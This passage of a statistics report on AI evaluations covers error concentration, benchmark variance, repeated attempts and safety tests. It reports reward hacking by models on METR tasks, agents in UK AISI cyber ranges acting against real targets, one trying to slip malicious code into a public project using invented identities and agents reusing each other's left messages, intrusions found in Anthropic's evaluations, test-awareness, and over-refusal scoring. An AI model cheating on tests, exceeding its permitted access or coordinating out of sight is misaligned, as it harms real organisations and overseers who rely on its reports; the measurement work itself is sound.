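These numbers are a reason to test a short list of groups chosen in advance. The evaluator can then collect enough cases for each group, and nobody can suspect the evaluator of picking groups because their results looked bad. A group's weakness may also have a shared cause that developers can fix for all its members at once, as with speech recognisers trained on too few Black speakers. Those speakers could not easily have avoided the problem by changing supplier, because all five systems had the same weakness.

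The opposing view is that most failures lie outside any short list of weak groups. In the first example, 45 of the 65 errors fell outside the weak group, and 50 would remain even if that group did as well as everyone else. False arrests also happen outside the groups most at risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that wrongful matches and arrests have mostly involved non-white people, but police also jailed a white grandmother from Tennessee for nearly six months. Improving results for the groups most at risk would not necessarily have helped her.

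Comparing named groups can also miss where errors concentrate. The category "Black speakers" was too broad to describe the difficulty in Rochester, and "Black people" hid a 25-fold difference between men and women in the police test. No demographic list would have included patients without a chest drain. A radiologist had to find that group by looking at individual failures before anyone could measure the gap.

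The objection is a strong argument against treating equal group averages as proof that a system is safe for individuals. It is a much weaker argument for skipping the group tests, because reviewing failures one by one can hide differences between groups. Someone who reviewed only the 65 errors in the first example would see 45 people from outside the group and 20 from within it, and could easily conclude that errors were not concentrated in the group. The fourfold difference in risk appears only after also counting the people the system judged correctly.

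## Concentration in capability evaluations

Capability evaluations, which measure what AI systems can do, are better suited than the Fragile Families Challenge to separating hard cases from weak systems and luck, because an evaluator can ask a language model the same question repeatedly, while a family's outcome can be observed only once. They also compare systems that differ far more in skill than the Challenge's entries did, so errors might be expected to depend less on the case.

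### Thirty runs of the same questions

In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on six tasks. The tasks range from arithmetic puzzles and programming to writing sonnets, and each has 50 to 109 questions. One experiment tested one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, with ten reasoning strategies. Some strategies simply ask for the answer, while others search a tree of partial solutions. The other experiment tested 12 models that answered the questions directly. The researchers ran most pairings of a task with a strategy or model 30 times, though some models completed only 10 or 20 runs of a task.

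The researchers recorded a result for every question in every run and divided the variation in results among its sources in a fixed order. They started with the task and the system, then moved to their interaction, each question's difficulty, the interaction between system and question, the run, and the number of tokens (word fragments) used.

| Source of variation | Ten strategies, one model | Twelve models, one prompting method |
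|---|---|---|
| Tasks, questions, systems and their interactions | 68.3% | 71.9% |
| Tokens used | 5.7% | 0.8% |
| Effect of the run | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Unexplained | 24.8% | 26.7% |

Potatmitis and colleagues count everything above the last row as structured, which gives their headline figure of about three quarters. The largest parts of the first row are the difficulty of individual questions and the interactions of system with task and system with question. Average differences between systems are smaller, even though the models' overall scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.76. The case clearly matters, but when one system gets a question wrong, another can often answer it. This is a weaker form of concentration than in the Fragile Families heatmaps, where every team mispredicted the same families.

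Some of the interaction comes from answer formatting more than ability. One tree-search strategy scored close to zero on three tasks where other strategies, using the same model, scored up to 0.47, which the researchers attribute to answers in the wrong format. When they rewrote the prompts and the code that extracts answers, the average score for direct questioning rose from 0.11 to 0.31.

The split also depends on the order in which the terms are entered. If hard questions draw longer answers, difficulty and token use overlap, and the variation they share is attributed to whichever is entered first. Token use was entered last, so the 5.7% is only the variation it explains beyond the other terms. Entering it first could increase its share and reduce that of question difficulty.

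The effect of the run is small, but individual results may still change often between runs, because the effect measures only whether a whole run went better or worse than other runs of the same system on the same task. Suppose a model answers 100 questions twice. On the second run, ten answers change from right to wrong and ten others from wrong to right. Both runs have the same score, so the effect of the run is zero, although a fifth of the results changed.

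The decomposition already has a term for each pairing of system and question, so run-to-run changes on individual questions end up mostly in the unexplained variation. They make up closer to 25% of the total than 1%. The whole-run effect would be small anyway, because luck on individual questions mostly averages out over a run. With this many questions, independent luck alone would produce a whole-run effect of about 0.3%.

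This variation persists at a temperature of zero, the setting that minimizes randomness in the choice of each token. Potatmitis and colleagues tested three strategies on three tasks at this setting, and scores varied about as much between runs as they did at the usual temperature. Possible causes include how providers batch requests and randomness in the strategies themselves.

### Task, model and scaffold

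With agents, the scaffold is another possible source of variation. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy and colleagues analysed 22 benchmarks, but most of their results come from the nine in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which cover web browsing, customer service, programming and scientific work. The data for those nine include 29,923 attempts at 1,117 tasks by 54 models in 13 scaffolds, counting the same model with a different reasoning setting as a separate model. They used the other 13, which have few tasks each, mainly to check a result about combining benchmarks.

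The table gives the typical size of each effect in log-odds, which is the scale of the Rasch model. It also gives two versions of the variance shares. One comes from modeling the log-odds of success, and the other from treating each pass or fail as an ordinary number, 1 or 0.

| Source | Standard deviation (log-odds) | Share of variation in log-odds | Share of variation in raw results |
|---|---|---|---|
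| Benchmark | 2.45 | 29.9% | 7.5% |
| Task within a benchmark | 2.41 | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| Model | 0.78 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Scaffold | 0.79 | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| Task × scaffold | 1.03 | 5.5% | 7.0% |
| Task × model | 0.88 | 4.0% | 4.7% |
| Other interactions | | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Remainder | 1.81 | 16.8% | 45.6% |

Suppose an average model has a 50% chance of succeeding at an average task. It would have a 92% chance on a task one standard deviation easier, while a model one standard deviation better would have a 69% chance on the original task.

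The remainder mixes run-to-run variation with the highest-order interaction, because the leaderboard rarely repeats an attempt. Hardy and colleagues estimated the shares of variation in five ways. The size of the remainder changed greatly with the method, but in all five, task difficulty within a benchmark accounted for about eight to ten times as much variation as differences between models.

Even when results depend this much on the task, using enough tasks can make rankings reliable. With the standard deviations in the table, ranking complete systems on one task would have a reliability of only about 0.2. With 100 tasks, the reliability would be 0.96, within the 0.94 to 0.99 range that Hardy and colleagues found for such systems.

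The leaderboards rank the underlying models much less reliably. More tasks would hardly help, because each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark with 300 tasks, adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, rather than using one, would raise the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75, because a model would gain less from happening to suit a particular benchmark.

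Scaffolds also affect which tasks an agent solves. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that scaffolds affect this more than models do (that the task-by-scaffold variance exceeds the task-by-model variance). A developer could then change which tasks an agent solves by rewriting its scaffold software, without changing the model or necessarily raising the average score.

The evidence that scaffolds have a larger effect than models on which tasks get solved is modest. The two standard deviations are close, at 1.03 for scaffolds and 0.88 for models. In separate estimates for each benchmark, the scaffold interaction is larger than the model interaction on only five of the nine. One of the five estimation methods, which compares distances between results and doesn't assume that effects add up, reverses the order, with 14% for scaffolds and 24% for models. Most scaffolds also appear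 on only one benchmark, often the one their developers built them for. It is safer to conclude that the two effects are roughly similar in size.

The small share for models partly reflects how similar current frontier models are, as Hardy and colleagues point out.

### Task length as a theory of difficulty

A leaderboard measures how hard a task is by how often AI systems fail it, so the estimate changes with the systems. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, instead uses the time a skilled person needs for the task. Its time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. The underlying model resembles the Rasch model, with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty:

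P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. Going from one minute to two lowers the log-odds by the same amount as going from four hours to eight.

On its original set of tasks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% chance on tasks of 27 minutes. These two points determine the slope:

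- The log-odds are 0 at 50% and ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 at 80%.
- The lengths are log₂(289 / 27) = 3.42 doublings apart.
- The slope is 1.39 / 3.42, or about 0.4 per doubling.

Each doubling in task length therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third, which is a gentle slope. If β were 2, a model with the same 50% horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about three hours, rather than 27 minutes.

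How much of the variation in results task length explains depends on the range of lengths tested. Suppose a test has tasks that take a person from 1 minute to 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours), with one task at each doubling. The curve gives success rates from 96% for the shortest task to 32% for the longest, with an average of 72%. The variance of a single result is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.20, and the variance between the success rates is 0.046. Even over this thousandfold range, length explains about 23% of the variation in single results.

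The other 77% combines chance on each attempt with differences between tasks of equal length, and the curve can't separate them. On tasks that take a person 4 hours 49 minutes, Opus 4.5 may have a 50% chance of solving each one, or it may always solve half of them and never solve the others. Tasks of equal length could differ in difficulty for a model because a person spends hours reading files that a model processes in seconds, or because a visual check that is quick for a person is hard for a model.

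The leaderboard results suggest that differences like these are substantial. At a slope of 0.4, the standard deviation of 2.41 between tasks in the same benchmark corresponds to about six doublings of task length, roughly from five minutes to five hours. Some of that spread will come from length. The comparison is also rough because the tasks are different, and because a curve fitted to many kinds of task at once is flatter than the curve for any single kind.

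METR's estimates also change with its tasks. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR used a revised task set and put Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes instead of 289. A correction in March then lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. A model that solves nearly every task leaves few failures from which to estimate a curve, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

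### Larger gaps between systems

In METR's figures, the differences between systems are larger over a longer period. In its January table, GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes, a difference of 6.5 doublings. At a slope of 0.4 log-odds per doubling, that is a gap of 2.6 log-odds, so Opus 4.5 would succeed on about 93% of the tasks that GPT-4 completes half the time. This estimate is approximate because it applies the slope from the original tasks to both models.

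A gap of 2.6 is more than three times the standard deviation between models on the agent leaderboards, and slightly more than the standard deviation between tasks. Whether the task matters more than the model therefore depends on which models are compared. The task matters far more among models that a customer might choose between today, but over less than three years of development, the change of model mattered about as much as a typical difference between tasks.

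In the Fragile Families Challenge, the best submissions barely beat a simple regression. The data may have lacked much of the information the teams needed to predict better. A sound benchmark task, by contrast, usually contains the information a system needs or lets the system look it up, so better systems can keep improving their scores, as they did on FrontierMath.

Evaluators can also use the time a task takes humans as a weak guide to its difficulty before any system attempts it. A task family's column in the heatmaps, by contrast, could be drawn only after the family's outcome was known.

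### What another attempt is worth

Repeated attempts help most when the failures are spread evenly across tasks. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on the programming tasks in SWE-bench Lite, with up to 250 attempts per task. The model solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt and 56% at least once in 250 attempts.

If every task had a 15.9% chance of success, 27 attempts would have been enough to solve 99% of them. If the model always solved the same 15.9% and never the others, the extra attempts would have achieved nothing. The actual result is between these extremes, so some tasks must have much lower chances than others. Suppose task i has a success probability of pᵢ on each independent attempt. The share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts is then

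pass@k = 1 − average of (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) describes the spread of these probabilities with Beta distributions, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, and fits them to published results for several models. Only one Beta distribution, with parameters of about 0.12 and 0.65, matches both figures from Brown and colleagues. The table shows what it implies.

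| Attempts per task | Every task has a 15.9% chance | Beta distribution | The same 15.9% always succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 10 | 82% | 35% | 16% |
| 250 | 100% | 56% | 16% |
| 2,500 | 100% | 67% | 16% |

Under this distribution, about half of the tasks have a success rate below 1%. The correlation between two attempts at the same task is 0.57, on a scale where 0 means failures are spread evenly across tasks and 1 means they are confined to the same tasks. This is just below the range of 0.59 to 0.95 that *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* reports for LeetCode problems. The exact figures depend on the Beta assumption, which two data points are too few to test.

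For any single task, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average of this chance over many tasks falls much more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) attributes this to a long tail of tasks with very low success rates. After k attempts, the model has probably solved most tasks with a success rate well above 1/k, so the unsolved tasks are mainly those with lower rates. After 100 attempts, for example, they are mostly tasks with a success rate below about 1%.

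*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same result for any distribution whose density near zero has the form c × p^(α−1). For large k,

1 − pass@k ≈ c × Γ(α) × k^−α

where Γ is the gamma function, which is a constant once α is fixed. The exponent α depends only on the hardest tasks, and a smaller α means that more of them have very low success rates. For the Beta distribution in the table, α is about 0.12, so halving the unsolved share from 44% to 22% would take roughly 290 times as many attempts, or more than 70,000 per task.

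Even that assumes every task has some chance of success. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* allows for a ceiling on the share of tasks a model can solve. A task with no chance of success, perhaps because its tests reject every correct solution, stays unsolved however many times the model tries. Failed attempts alone can't identify such a task, as with the unsolved FrontierMath problems.

A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can recognise the successful attempt. In programming and formal mathematics, a computer can often check the answers, and Brown and colleagues found that extra attempts directly improved performance there. Without such a check, someone with 250 answers to a hard question may have no good way to find the correct one. A majority vote would usually fail on the tasks that the model solves only with repeated attempts, because its answers to those tasks are wrong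 far more often than right.

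## Concentration in safety evaluations

Repeated attempts help a model solve hard tasks, but they give it more chances to cause harm. Safety evaluations test for unwanted acts, such as cheating on a task, giving dangerous instructions or attacking a computer outside the test. These acts are usually rare, and a single one can matter more than thousands of harmless answers. An average failure rate shows how many unwanted acts to expect, but not how serious they are or whether repeating the same request would lead to another.

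### One failure in a thousand requests

Suppose two assistants each fail on one request in 1,000 on average. The scattered assistant has a 0.1% chance of failing on each request. The concentrated assistant always fails on one type of request, which makes up 0.1% of what people send, and never fails on anything else.

If a tester sends 1,000 random requests, each once, both assistants have a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of failing at least once. The number of failures also follows the same distribution for both, so the tester can't distinguish them from any result of this test. The tester can nearly always distinguish them by resending a failed request.

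| | Scattered failures | Concentrated failures |
|---|---|---|
| At least one failure in 1,000 random requests, each sent once | 63% | 63% |
| At least one failure in 100 random requests, each sent ten times | 63% | 10% |
| A failed request fails again when resent | 0.1% | 100% |
| Someone who sends one random request 1,000 times sees a failure | 63% | 0.1% |

When failures concentrate on particular requests, a tester with a limited budget should send many different requests first and repeat only the ones that fail. If one request in 1,000 fails, the tester still needs about 3,000 random requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

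At a million requests a day, each assistant fails about 1,000 times. One assistant's failures are concentrated on particular cases, which makes them easier to block, but anyone who finds its weakness can make it fail every time.

### Forecasting the worst request

Real requests probably lie between these extremes, each with its own chance of failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this chance the elicitation probability and uses it to forecast how bad the worst of many requests will be. A request that gets a safe reply once may still have a one in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful one, so measuring the probability is more informative than recording a pass.

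The method has four steps:

- Estimate the elicitation probability p of every request in a small test, either from the probabilities the model gives to a particular harmful output or by sampling many replies.
- Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
- Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ.
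- Extend the line to the score that only one request in n exceeds, ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a, and convert it back to a probability.

On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks −ln p by the same factor. In this invented example, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 requests, and the method forecasts the rest.

| Number of requests | Chance that the worst one produces a harmful reply |
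|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A tester who sent each of those 1,000 requests once would have at most a 10% chance of seeing a harmful reply, but the forecast for a million requests is worrying.

The straight line rests on an assumption about the tail, the few requests with the highest probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, shows that under fairly general conditions such tails approach one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape. This can go wrong with the concentrated assistant. If one request in 10,000 is of a type that always fails and the rest have tiny probabilities of failure, a test of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of missing that type, and the ten highest scores would then contain no sign of it.

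To measure the accuracy of their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of up to 90,000, using two Claude models and the base versions of both. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They report a lower figure, 72%, for their main set of worst-request forecasts. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

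The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Most of these errors involved tiny probabilities, since the average error measured in percentage points was below two.

The method also worked for requests not written to cause harm. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up an assistant for a job such as sales or medical advice, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by five percentage points on average. The error was 14 points on questions where no prompt in the small test had pushed that probability above 50%, which are the questions a developer would most want to forecast.

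These tests drew the small sample and the large one from the same source. Real users change their habits, and attackers adapt to what they learn, so a developer can't count on the same accuracy after release.

### Cheating by task and by model

Reward hacking, or cheating, means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. In June 2025, METR published rates for OpenAI's model o3 on two sets of tasks. The model cheated in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on RE-Bench, a small set of AI research problems, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on HCAST, a broader set made up largely of software tasks. On one RE-Bench problem, it cheated in every run. RE-Bench accounted for 11% of the runs and 83% of the cheating, so the combined rate of 3.9% describes neither set well. METR thought o3 probably cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring program there.

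A year later, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. It published no rate, and it cautions that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also influence how often a model cheats. The model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
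|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | |

Excluding the detected cheating attempts left several long tasks with no data, so every run METR had for those tasks must have included one. Long tasks provide most of the evidence about a strong model's limits, so cheating on them affects the estimate far more than the same number of attempts on short tasks would.

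Some published rates are also easy to misread because of their denominator. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article about the study, 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. If the models succeeded in a quarter of their runs on those tasks, successful runs with cheating would make up 4% of all runs, and any failed runs with cheating would add to that share.

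Models given the same tasks can also cheat at very different rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with available shortcuts, such as skipping a required check. Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and varied sharply with how developers had trained the models after pretraining.

Even the difference between cheating rates of 0% and 13.9% would look small in a variance decomposition. If 13 models have equal numbers of runs and rates within this range, differences between models explain at most 13% of the variation in individual results. The share is that high only if one model cheats in 13.9% of its runs and the others never cheat. If the rates were spread evenly over the range, the share would be about 2.5%.

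METR's figures compare different tasks for one model, o3, while Thaman's compare different models on the same tasks. Determining whether the task or the model matters more would require separate results for each model on each task, which neither set of averages provides.

### Real targets in cyber tests

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found much more serious unwanted behaviour while testing seven models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to solve a security challenge. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and asked for the developers' filters against cyber misuse to be switched off. Its *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to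 accept it. A human reviewer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

| | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

(The nine runs for Mythos 5 follow from the totals, since both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions occurred in one run.)

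The runs weren't independent. If they had been, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol about 2% of the time. But one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions also belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. The count of 17 is therefore closer to a few connected episodes than to 17 separate pieces of evidence about the model.

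The scenario may also have contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond the intended task to solve the challenge. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks may push models towards such behaviour, though some agents acted this way even with correct instructions. The incident report doesn't give each model's results separately for the two ranges, or for the faulty and correct prompts. If Mythos 5 received the faulty prompt more often, the prompt would explain some of its excess incidents. The absence of incidents among the other five models is also weak evidence, because zero in 44 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6.6%.

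Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own cyber evaluations in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to an organisation's systems. Willison (2026), in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, quotes a more detailed count of six runs (about one in 23,500), four of which affected the same organisation.

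All three incidents involved the test environment of one outside partner, Irregular, so the rate in that environment must have been higher than one in 23,500. To calculate it, we would need the number of runs that used Irregular's environment. Anthropic (2026) later reported that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

AISI's 8% is almost 2,000 times Anthropic's rate, but AISI counted attempts in tests that allowed internet access, while Anthropic counted actual intrusions in tests that should have been sealed off.

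### What the items in a safety benchmark measure

Many safety scores come from benchmarks with fixed sets of prompts, where a low score may have little to do with unsafe behaviour. *BenchMIRT* (Allen Institute for AI, 2026) applies item response theory to the results of 100 open models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. It estimates several abilities for each model instead of one, and how strongly each question depends on them. The analysis used no information about which benchmarks were meant to measure safety, but it found two main dimensions, which the researchers identified as safety and general reasoning.

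Most tests of whether models comply with harmful requests correlated strongly with the safety dimension, at 0.84 to 0.91 in absolute value. (The published values are negative, apparently because that scale is reversed.) Other tests correlated with it much less. Scores on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and hardly at all with safety. One BBQ question is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book a ride, and a model can get it wrong by confusing the two.

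Scores on WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge, had a correlation of −0.89 with general reasoning. Models score better when they don't supply this knowledge, so a model can score well because it lacks it.

Items within one benchmark can also measure different things. WildJailbreak has 2,250 items, of which 250 are harmless requests that a model should answer. A model that refused everything would score 2,000 / 2,250 = 89% despite being useless. Scores on the harmful items followed the safety dimension, while scores on the harmless ones were closer to general reasoning. Reporting the two sets separately would reveal excessive refusals.

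BenchMIRT predicted with 79% accuracy whether a model would answer an unseen question correctly, compared with 70% for a method that assumes a model does equally well on every question in a benchmark. The comparison confirms that questions differ, but the simpler method is a weak baseline because it ignores the difficulty of each question. A fairer test of BenchMIRT's two dimensions would compare it with a statistical model that gives each AI model a single ability score and each question a difficulty score.

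Ai2 notes other limits. All 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier, and a different choice of benchmarks might produce different dimensions. The plain average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models on unseen questions.

### When the wording outweighs the model

Even with carefully chosen cases, results can depend on how the evaluator asks about them. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, tested this by asking eight models about 15 possible outcomes for an AI system, including shutdown, human oversight and the loss of memory between conversations. Hung presented each outcome in five question formats, called instruments, and repeated everything five times. In some formats, the model chooses between two outcomes. In others, the evaluator makes an option progressively worse until the model gives it up, or measures how much of one outcome the model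 would trade for another.

Only five models gave enough usable answers for the full analysis.

| Source of variation in the preference scores | Share |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 17.9% |
| Instrument × outcome | 29.7% |
| Model × outcome | 2.7% |
| Model × instrument × outcome | 18.6% |
| Variation between repeats | 31.1% |

The third row is the part of a model's preferences that stays the same across instruments, and the fourth is the part that changes with the instrument. Together they cover all the differences between models' preferences, and the changing part makes up 87.6% of the total. In simulated data with no instrument effect, that share averaged 28% and exceeded 36.5% only one time in 20, so noise alone can't explain the result.

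A study with one instrument and one repeat would have a generalizability coefficient of only 0.05. Reaching 0.8 would take about 38 instruments. But some preferences were much more stable than others. With all five instruments, the coefficient was 0.89 for human oversight and 0.31 for shutdown. On four outcomes, including memory loss and the deletion of a model's weights, Hung couldn't distinguish any stable difference between models from noise.

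The study's result may not hold for models that often decline to answer, because one of the three models it excluded was Claude, which refused 18% of the questions. Two of the five instruments ranked the outcomes almost identically (a correlation of 0.99), and another two ranked them similarly (0.86), so the study has closer to three kinds of question than five. Hung also rescaled the scores so that the average difference between models was zero. The 87.6% therefore measures how models rank the outcomes, not whether one model objects more than another overall.

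Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found an even smaller role for the model in a measure of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its safety scores would be misleading. To measure this recognition, researchers compare the model's internal activity on prompts that announce a test and prompts that resemble ordinary use. They then check how well the difference separates other test prompts from real ones.

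Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and put the same task text into each of the 36 combinations. Across four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, awareness of being tested appeared to rise with size in 21 combinations and fall in 15. In one example, changing only the ordinary-use wording moved the correlation between awareness and size from +0.94 to −0.82. Two earlier studies had disagreed about the direction, and both of their published results fell within Noël's range.

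Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in scores. With one wording and one set of test items, the generalizability coefficient was 0.018. An unlimited number of items would raise it only to 0.021, while an unlimited number of wordings would raise it to 0.54. Agent leaderboards face the same limit when they add tasks but not scaffolds.

The model's share may be as low as 0.8% because the four models in this calculation are small and closely related. That figure may not hold for very different frontier models.

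Both studies found that the model mattered mainly in combination with the question. *Safety Under Scaffolding* found the same pattern, with the interaction between model and benchmark as the largest component of variation. Comparing only the effects of scenario and model may therefore leave out the largest source of variation, at least for preferences and test scores. Nobody has shown the same for rare harmful actions, because the cyber incidents are too few and too closely connected for such an analysis.

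### Safety across languages

Changing a test's language changes the wording of every case, and evaluators can treat languages as subgroups, as they do accents in speech recognition. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, government bodies from several countries tested two open models in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili, using more than 6,000 prompts that covered five kinds of harm. The strength of the models' safeguards and the reliability of the language model that graded their answers both varied with the language and the kind of harm.

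Unreliable grading can reverse a comparison. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts in both English and Telugu, and the grader catches 95% of those answers in English but 60% in Telugu. The recorded rates would be 9.5% and 6%, so the model would wrongly look safer in Telugu. Human reviewers could correct for this by reading a sample of answers in each language, including answers that the grader passed.

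Rare failures make the comparison even harder. The exercise had roughly 600 prompts per language. If a model failed on one prompt in 1,000 in English and three in 1,000 in Telugu, there would be a 16% chance that none of the 600 Telugu prompts produced a failure. An evaluator would need about 8,000 prompts in each language for an 80% chance of detecting the threefold difference at the 5% significance level.

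## What to report alongside an average score

The more a system's errors concentrate on particular cases, the less an evaluator learns from running those cases again. This limits how precise an average score can be. If an evaluator runs a system k times on each of n cases, then

variance of the average = (case variance / n) + (run variance / (n × k))

Case variance is how much the cases' long-run success rates differ, and run variance is the average variation between runs of the same case. The standard error is the square root of the total, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the average. Miller (2024) derives the formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* by treating test questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population.

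### More runs or more cases

The number of runs divides only the run variance, so extra runs can't reduce the uncertainty from happening to draw easy or hard cases. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, of an 80% score on 500 cases.

| Runs per case | Every case fails 20% of the time | Half the variance lies between cases | The same 20% of cases always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
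| 1 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 1.33 | 1.79 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.26 | 1.79 |

In the last column, every extra run repeats a result the evaluator already has. New cases lower the standard error whatever the pattern of errors. Running 5,000 cases once takes as many attempts as running 500 cases ten times, and gives a standard error of 0.57 points in all three columns.

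*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* tested this trade-off on the MMLU knowledge test with a fixed number of model calls. Asking each question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the calls to ask more questions, then to try different prompt wordings once the questions ran out.

Evaluators need some repeated runs to find out whether errors concentrate on particular cases, but they have to average each case's runs before computing a confidence interval. *scBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on single-cell gene activity data, runs each of its 394 tasks three times and computes the interval from the 394 task averages. Treating the 1,182 runs as independent would make the interval too narrow. If the variance between tasks equaled the variance between runs of the same task, the correct standard error would be 41%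 larger than the one that assumes independent runs.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove run variance. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly ranges evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. At zero temperature it always gives its likelier answer, so it gets half of the questions right every time and the other half wrong every time. This removes the run variance but triples the case variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. An evaluator who tests only at zero temperature would find errors more concentrated than they are at the usual setting.

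The first term of the formula drops out for a claim about a benchmark's own fixed questions, and repeated runs can make the estimate arbitrarily precise. NIST notes that two models may therefore differ significantly on those questions but not on the wider population of similar questions.

NIST also reports a case where the two kinds of variance show a difference that the averages don't. A set of language models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one with word problems about small tables of data and one about whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on each question but their accuracy varied more from question to question, so their errors were more concentrated on particular questions.

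### Two systems on the same cases

Shared difficulty makes a second system less useful as a check on the first, but it makes a comparison between them more precise. If Systems A and B score 80% and 82% on 500 cases, an analyst who knows only the averages has to add the two variances:

standard error of the difference = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²) = √(1.79² + 1.72²) = 2.5 points

If both systems attempted the same cases and the analyst has the result for each one, the formula becomes

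standard error of the difference = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B))

where r is the correlation between the two systems' results. With r = 0.6, the standard error falls to 1.6 points. In this example, B solves 36 cases that A fails, and A solves 26 cases that B fails. On the other 438 cases they get the same result, so it no longer matters how many of those cases were easy.

B's two-point lead could still be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from about −1.1 to +5.1 points. With pairing, a lead of this size would become statistically significant at about 1,200 cases, compared with about 3,000 without it. According to Miller, pairing increases precision without extra data, because even unrelated models tend to do worse on the same questions.

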